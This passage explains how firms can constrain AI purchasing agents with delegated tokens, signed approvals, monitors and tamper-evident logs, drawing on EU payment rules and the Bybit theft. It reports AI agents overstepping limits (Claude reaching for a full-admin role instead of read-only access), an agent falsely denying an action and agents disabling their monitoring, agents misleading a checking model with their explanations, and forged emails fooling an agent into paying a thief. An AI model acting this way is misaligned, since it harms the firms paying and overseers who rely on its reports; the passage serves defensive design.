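Companies may have commercial reasons to keep some agents out. Flanagan's example is an agent that compares prices and completes a purchase without its user seeing an advertisement. A large shop might call such an agent a security risk when its real objection is to losing advertising revenue. Requiring the keeper of the list to publish its criteria and hear appeals would help. Accepting users' own credentials would also give small developers a way in, but it requires more work from users.

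### The supplier's invoice with a delegated token

Suppose the firm gives its purchasing agent a delegated, key-bound token for the 48,000-euro invoice. The token names the manager as the subject and agent 7 as the actor. Its permissions specify the supplier, the account on file and the exact amount. Ordinary OAuth scopes are often too broad for this, but NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that supports more detailed permissions.

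If the bank understood such tokens, it could refuse several kinds of request without judging the email that prompted them:

- Agent 7 asks to pay the thief's account, which doesn't match the permission.
- Another program presents a stolen copy of the token but can't sign with agent 7's key.
- Agent 7 tries to change the supplier's account on file, which the bank lets the manager do but not an agent acting for her.
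- The manager has lost her authority to make payments, so her agent can no longer make them either.

For now, the firm might have to run these checks in its own payment software before sending the order to the bank. AP2 doesn't remove that need, because its initial version was designed mainly for payment cards, with bank transfers planned for later.

The token would also make an auditor's job easier. Suppose the agent has somehow paid a thief, perhaps because a clerk approved the wrong account. The auditor wants to know what happened:

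| The auditor's question | With the manager's own token | With the delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the payment order? | Apparently the manager | Agent 7 |
| On whose behalf? | The log doesn't distinguish | The manager's |
| What was the agent allowed to do? | Anything the manager could | Pay this invoice to the account on file |
| Which other payments need checking? | All those in the manager's name | Those by agent 7 |
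| Why did the agent send the order? | The token can't show this | The token can't show this |

This works only if the payment service saves the details of each token it accepts. To find out why the agent acted, the auditor also needs a record of what the agent read and what people approved.

The supplier could use delegation as well. If an AI assistant answers when the clerk calls to confirm the new account, the supplier's server could issue the assistant a token authorizing it to confirm bank details on the bookkeeper's behalf. The clerk's software would check the token's signature with a key that the firm already had on file.

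But a thief who has taken over the bookkeeper's login might be able to get such a token for his own assistant. The token would name the bookkeeper as the subject and carry the supplier's genuine signature. The clerk should therefore still call a director at the supplier before changing the account.

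## Tying human approval and records to what the agent actually does

The firm may want the manager to approve large payments herself, even if its purchasing agent has a narrow token. Suppose the agent sends her a chat message asking whether it may pay the usual supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros, and she clicks "Yes". She has approved only the text the agent wrote, and if a forged email has fooled the agent, that text can look normal while the payment order contains a thief's account number.

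*When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler's talk at the Black Hat security conference, gives an extreme example of this. A person approves what looks like a friend request, but the agent actually asks its tools to transfer funds.

A true summary can also leave out the important part. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it. A person who saw only "May I set up the billing access?" would probably have approved it.

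### Signing the exact action

The alternative is to have the manager approve the payment order itself:

1. The agent fills in an order with the receiving account, the amount and the invoice number.
2. A trusted component, made of ordinary code that the agent can't change, reads these values from the order and displays them.
3. The manager approves on her own device, which signs the values together with a nonce:

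   approval = Sign(manager's private key, account ‖ amount ‖ invoice ‖ nonce)

4. The payment service checks the signature against the order it is about to carry out. It refuses if any value differs or if it has already accepted that nonce.

The agent can carry the approval to the payment service but can't use it for anything else. Payment mandates apply the same method to shopping.

The display shouldn't include free text from the agent or the supplier, since a payment reference could read "confirmed by the finance director". The manager's device should also be separate from any computer the agent controls, or the agent might press the button itself.

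For a coding agent, the exact action is a command, but a command like "run tidy.py" doesn't show what tidy.py contains, and the agent could rewrite the file after the approval. The signature should therefore also cover a hash of the file.

### The European rule for payments

Banks in the EU already work in roughly this way. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a customer has to authenticate a remote electronic payment:

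- The payer must see the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one must make the code invalid.
- The bank must protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage.

Each code also works only once. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique, and the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, notes that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A signature from the manager's device gives the firm better evidence, because nobody who controls only the firm's servers could have produced it.

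Fraud statistics suggest that this kind of control leaves a large problem unsolved, because people can still be tricked into approving a payment. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), fraudulent credit transfers in the European Economic Area came to 2.5 billion euros in 2024. Payments that a fraudster tricked the payer into making accounted for 74% of that, up from 65% a year earlier, while payment orders that a fraudster altered accounted for only about 1%.

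The figures start in 2022, after the rule took effect, so they can't show how much it reduced altered orders. They do show that most of the remaining losses come from people who approve a payment to the wrong person. These people usually bear the loss themselves. The EBA (2025) reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024.

New EU payment rules are meant to help with such scams, including those in which a fraudster poses as the victim's bank. The EU Council adopted them on 29 October 2026, by 27 votes to 0 according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after its publication.

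### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. BlockSec (2026) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required signatures from at least three people. They prepared and approved transfers on a web page run by another company, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers had broken into the computer of a Safe developer, apparently on 4 February according to CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack*, and used it to add their own code to the page. The code did nothing unusual until one of Bybit's signers tried to approve a transaction:

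1. The page displayed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets.
2. When the signer went to sign it, the code saved a copy of the transfer and replaced the data with a different instruction, which would give the attackers control of the wallet.
3. The signer's wallet device received the replacement and signed it.
4. The code put the original transfer back, so that the next signer would see nothing wrong.
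5. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the other instruction themselves and emptied the wallet.

The web page could no longer be trusted once it loaded the attackers' code. The wallet devices still received the data the signers were really about to sign, but probably displayed it in a form that few people could check. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers would have seen. The malicious transaction differed from the expected one in some long strings of letters and digits and in an operation code, which was 1 instead of 0. Even the 1 might not have alarmed the signers, because Bybit had signed a genuine transaction with that code in January.

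The signatures worked as designed. They covered the true instruction, and changing it would have made them invalid. The approval failed because no screen outside the attackers' control showed, in readable form, what the instruction would do. Requiring three people to approve it didn't help because all three relied on the same page.

Safe has since made its servers reject a proposal if the signature doesn't match the transaction data. This check would have exposed the switch in step 4, but an attacker who controls the page could still submit matching data and display something else.

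Rivas and colleagues suggest two more changes. A simpler wallet that could only make transfers could have shown each one in readable form, and would have had no command for handing over control. A separate service could also have checked each transaction against fixed rules. If a rule had allowed this wallet to send money only to Bybit's other wallets, the service could have refused the instruction whatever the signers believed.

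### How often people approve without looking

Showing the exact action is useful only if somebody reads it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users to approve each command that might do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Perhaps they read plans more carefully, though they may also have more opinions about a plan than about a single command.

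In a more direct test, a research company hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work may do better. Anthropic also built the automated check and published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to these factors, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.

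These testers saw the text of the dangerous command, not a misleading summary, so a trusted display would have made no difference to most of them.

Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Almost all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off completely.

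### Ways to ask less often

There are several ways to reduce the number of requests, and each gives up something:

| Choice | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm | Someone must configure each new ability, and tasks that need the network or the rest of the computer break the isolation |
| Let the user write broad standing rules | A dangerous command can run without anybody seeing it |
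| Have another model check each action | The model makes mistakes, and an attacker can look for them |
| Approve a plan instead of each step | The agent may do something that the plan didn't mention |
| Approve many payments as one batch | Nobody is likely to read every account number |
| Exempt small payments and known payees | A thief can take small amounts, or exploit a mistake in the list of payees |

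Anthropic has chosen the third option. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it in March, and it became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August. In tests before the launch, the checking model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

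In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't asked it to overwrite the project's history.

This check depends on judging content, but its designers removed some of the content most likely to mislead it. The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the outside text the agent has read. Otherwise the agent might persuade the checking model that an action was safe because the user had "implicitly approved it earlier". When Anthropic included the explanations and outside text, the model did worse on the cases where Claude had gone too far. People reading an agent's explanation may well have the same problem.

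Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The European payment rules use the last two options in the table. A bank may skip strong authentication for payments of up to 30 euros until they total 100 euros or there have been five in a row, depending on which limit the bank uses. It may also skip strong authentication for payments to payees on the customer's trusted list, but not when the customer adds someone to the list. A series of equal payments to the same payee needs strong authentication only when the customer sets it up or changes it.

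For a batch of payments, the authentication code must be specific to the total and the payees. According to a question submitted to the EBA, one batch may contain thousands of account numbers. The rule, taken literally, also wouldn't catch a change that moved 10,000 euros from one payee in the batch to another, because the total and the payees would stay the same. A firm can prevent that by signing a hash of the whole file, but this doesn't make the file easier to read.

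The trusted list seems the best model for a purchasing agent, because a person then has to approve only what is new.

### Records that the agent can't write

Approvals show what a person agreed to, but the firm also needs to know what the agent did afterwards, and asking the agent isn't enough. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied an action it had taken, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

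The component that carries out an action should therefore write its record. For the firm, this is the payment service. It can save each order exactly as received, the token and approval that came with it, the decision and the time. It should also log refused orders, since a series of them may be the first sign that someone has fooled the agent. The agent's explanation may help an investigator, but the log should label it as the agent's statement.

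The log also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends assuming that the model might attack the trusted components. An agent with an administrator's password for the server that holds the log could change the log, which would make it little more reliable than the agent's own account of what it did.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable, including changes by employees. Each entry gets a hash calculated from its own text and the hash before it:

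hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entry n)

A toy version computes each "hash" by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the payment in thousands of euros, and keeping only the last two digits. The chain starts from 1, and the log records payments of 12,000, 48,000 and 5,000 euros. Later, a dishonest employee changes the second payment to 8,000.

| Entry | Original calculation | Original hash | Calculation after the change | New hash |
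|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 × 19 + 48 = 181 | 81 | 7 × 19 + 8 = 141 | 41 |
| 3 | 7 × 81 + 5 = 572 | 72 | 7 × 41 + 5 = 292 | 92 |

If the employee changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 41, but the log still contains 81. If the employee also replaces the 81 with 41, the third hash should be 92, but the log still contains 72. He can replace that as well, which makes the whole log consistent again. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash, 72, that the employee couldn't change. The firm could create such a copy by sending the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening.

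The toy hash is too weak for real use because changing the payment to 148,000 euros would leave the second hash at 81, and nobody would notice. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

The copy of the final hash also reveals whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain. It can't reveal a payment that the service never logged, or an entry that was false when the service wrote it. The firm should therefore compare the log with its bank statements, which the bank produces from its own records.

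### The approval screen for the supplier's payment

Suppose that the clerk and a colleague have confirmed the supplier's new account by phone and entered it in the supplier file. The firm requires the manager to approve the first payment to any new account. Her phone displays this:

| On the screen | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|
| Payee: supplier 4471, with its registered name | The supplier file |
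| Account: the full number, marked "changed 2 days ago, never paid before" | The payment order, checked against the supplier file |
| Amount: 48,000.00 euros | The payment order, checked against the purchase order |
| Goods: received in full | The delivery record |
| Change of account: confirmed by the clerk and a colleague | The signed approvals of both employees |

Nothing on the screen comes from the supplier's email or the agent's description of it. If the supplier wrote that the matter is urgent, the manager doesn't see that here.

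When she approves, her phone signs the account, the amount, the invoice number and a nonce, so the payment service will accept her approval only once and only for this payment.

If the account in the order doesn't match the supplier file, the manager shouldn't see an "Approve" button at all.

With 200 changes of bank details a year, the manager would see about four of these screens a week, and she can reasonably spend a few minutes on each. If she also had to approve every routine invoice, she would probably soon be approving them all without reading them.

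The manager still has to decide whether the payment is a good idea. The signature can't show whether the price was fair or whether the clerk made the call. If a thief has deceived the supplier's bookkeeper and everyone who checked with the bookkeeper, the screen will correctly display the thief's account number, and the manager's approval will be valid. The note that the account changed two days ago at least gives her a reason to ask the clerk whom he spoke to, and to call the supplier's director herself if his answer doesn't satisfy her.
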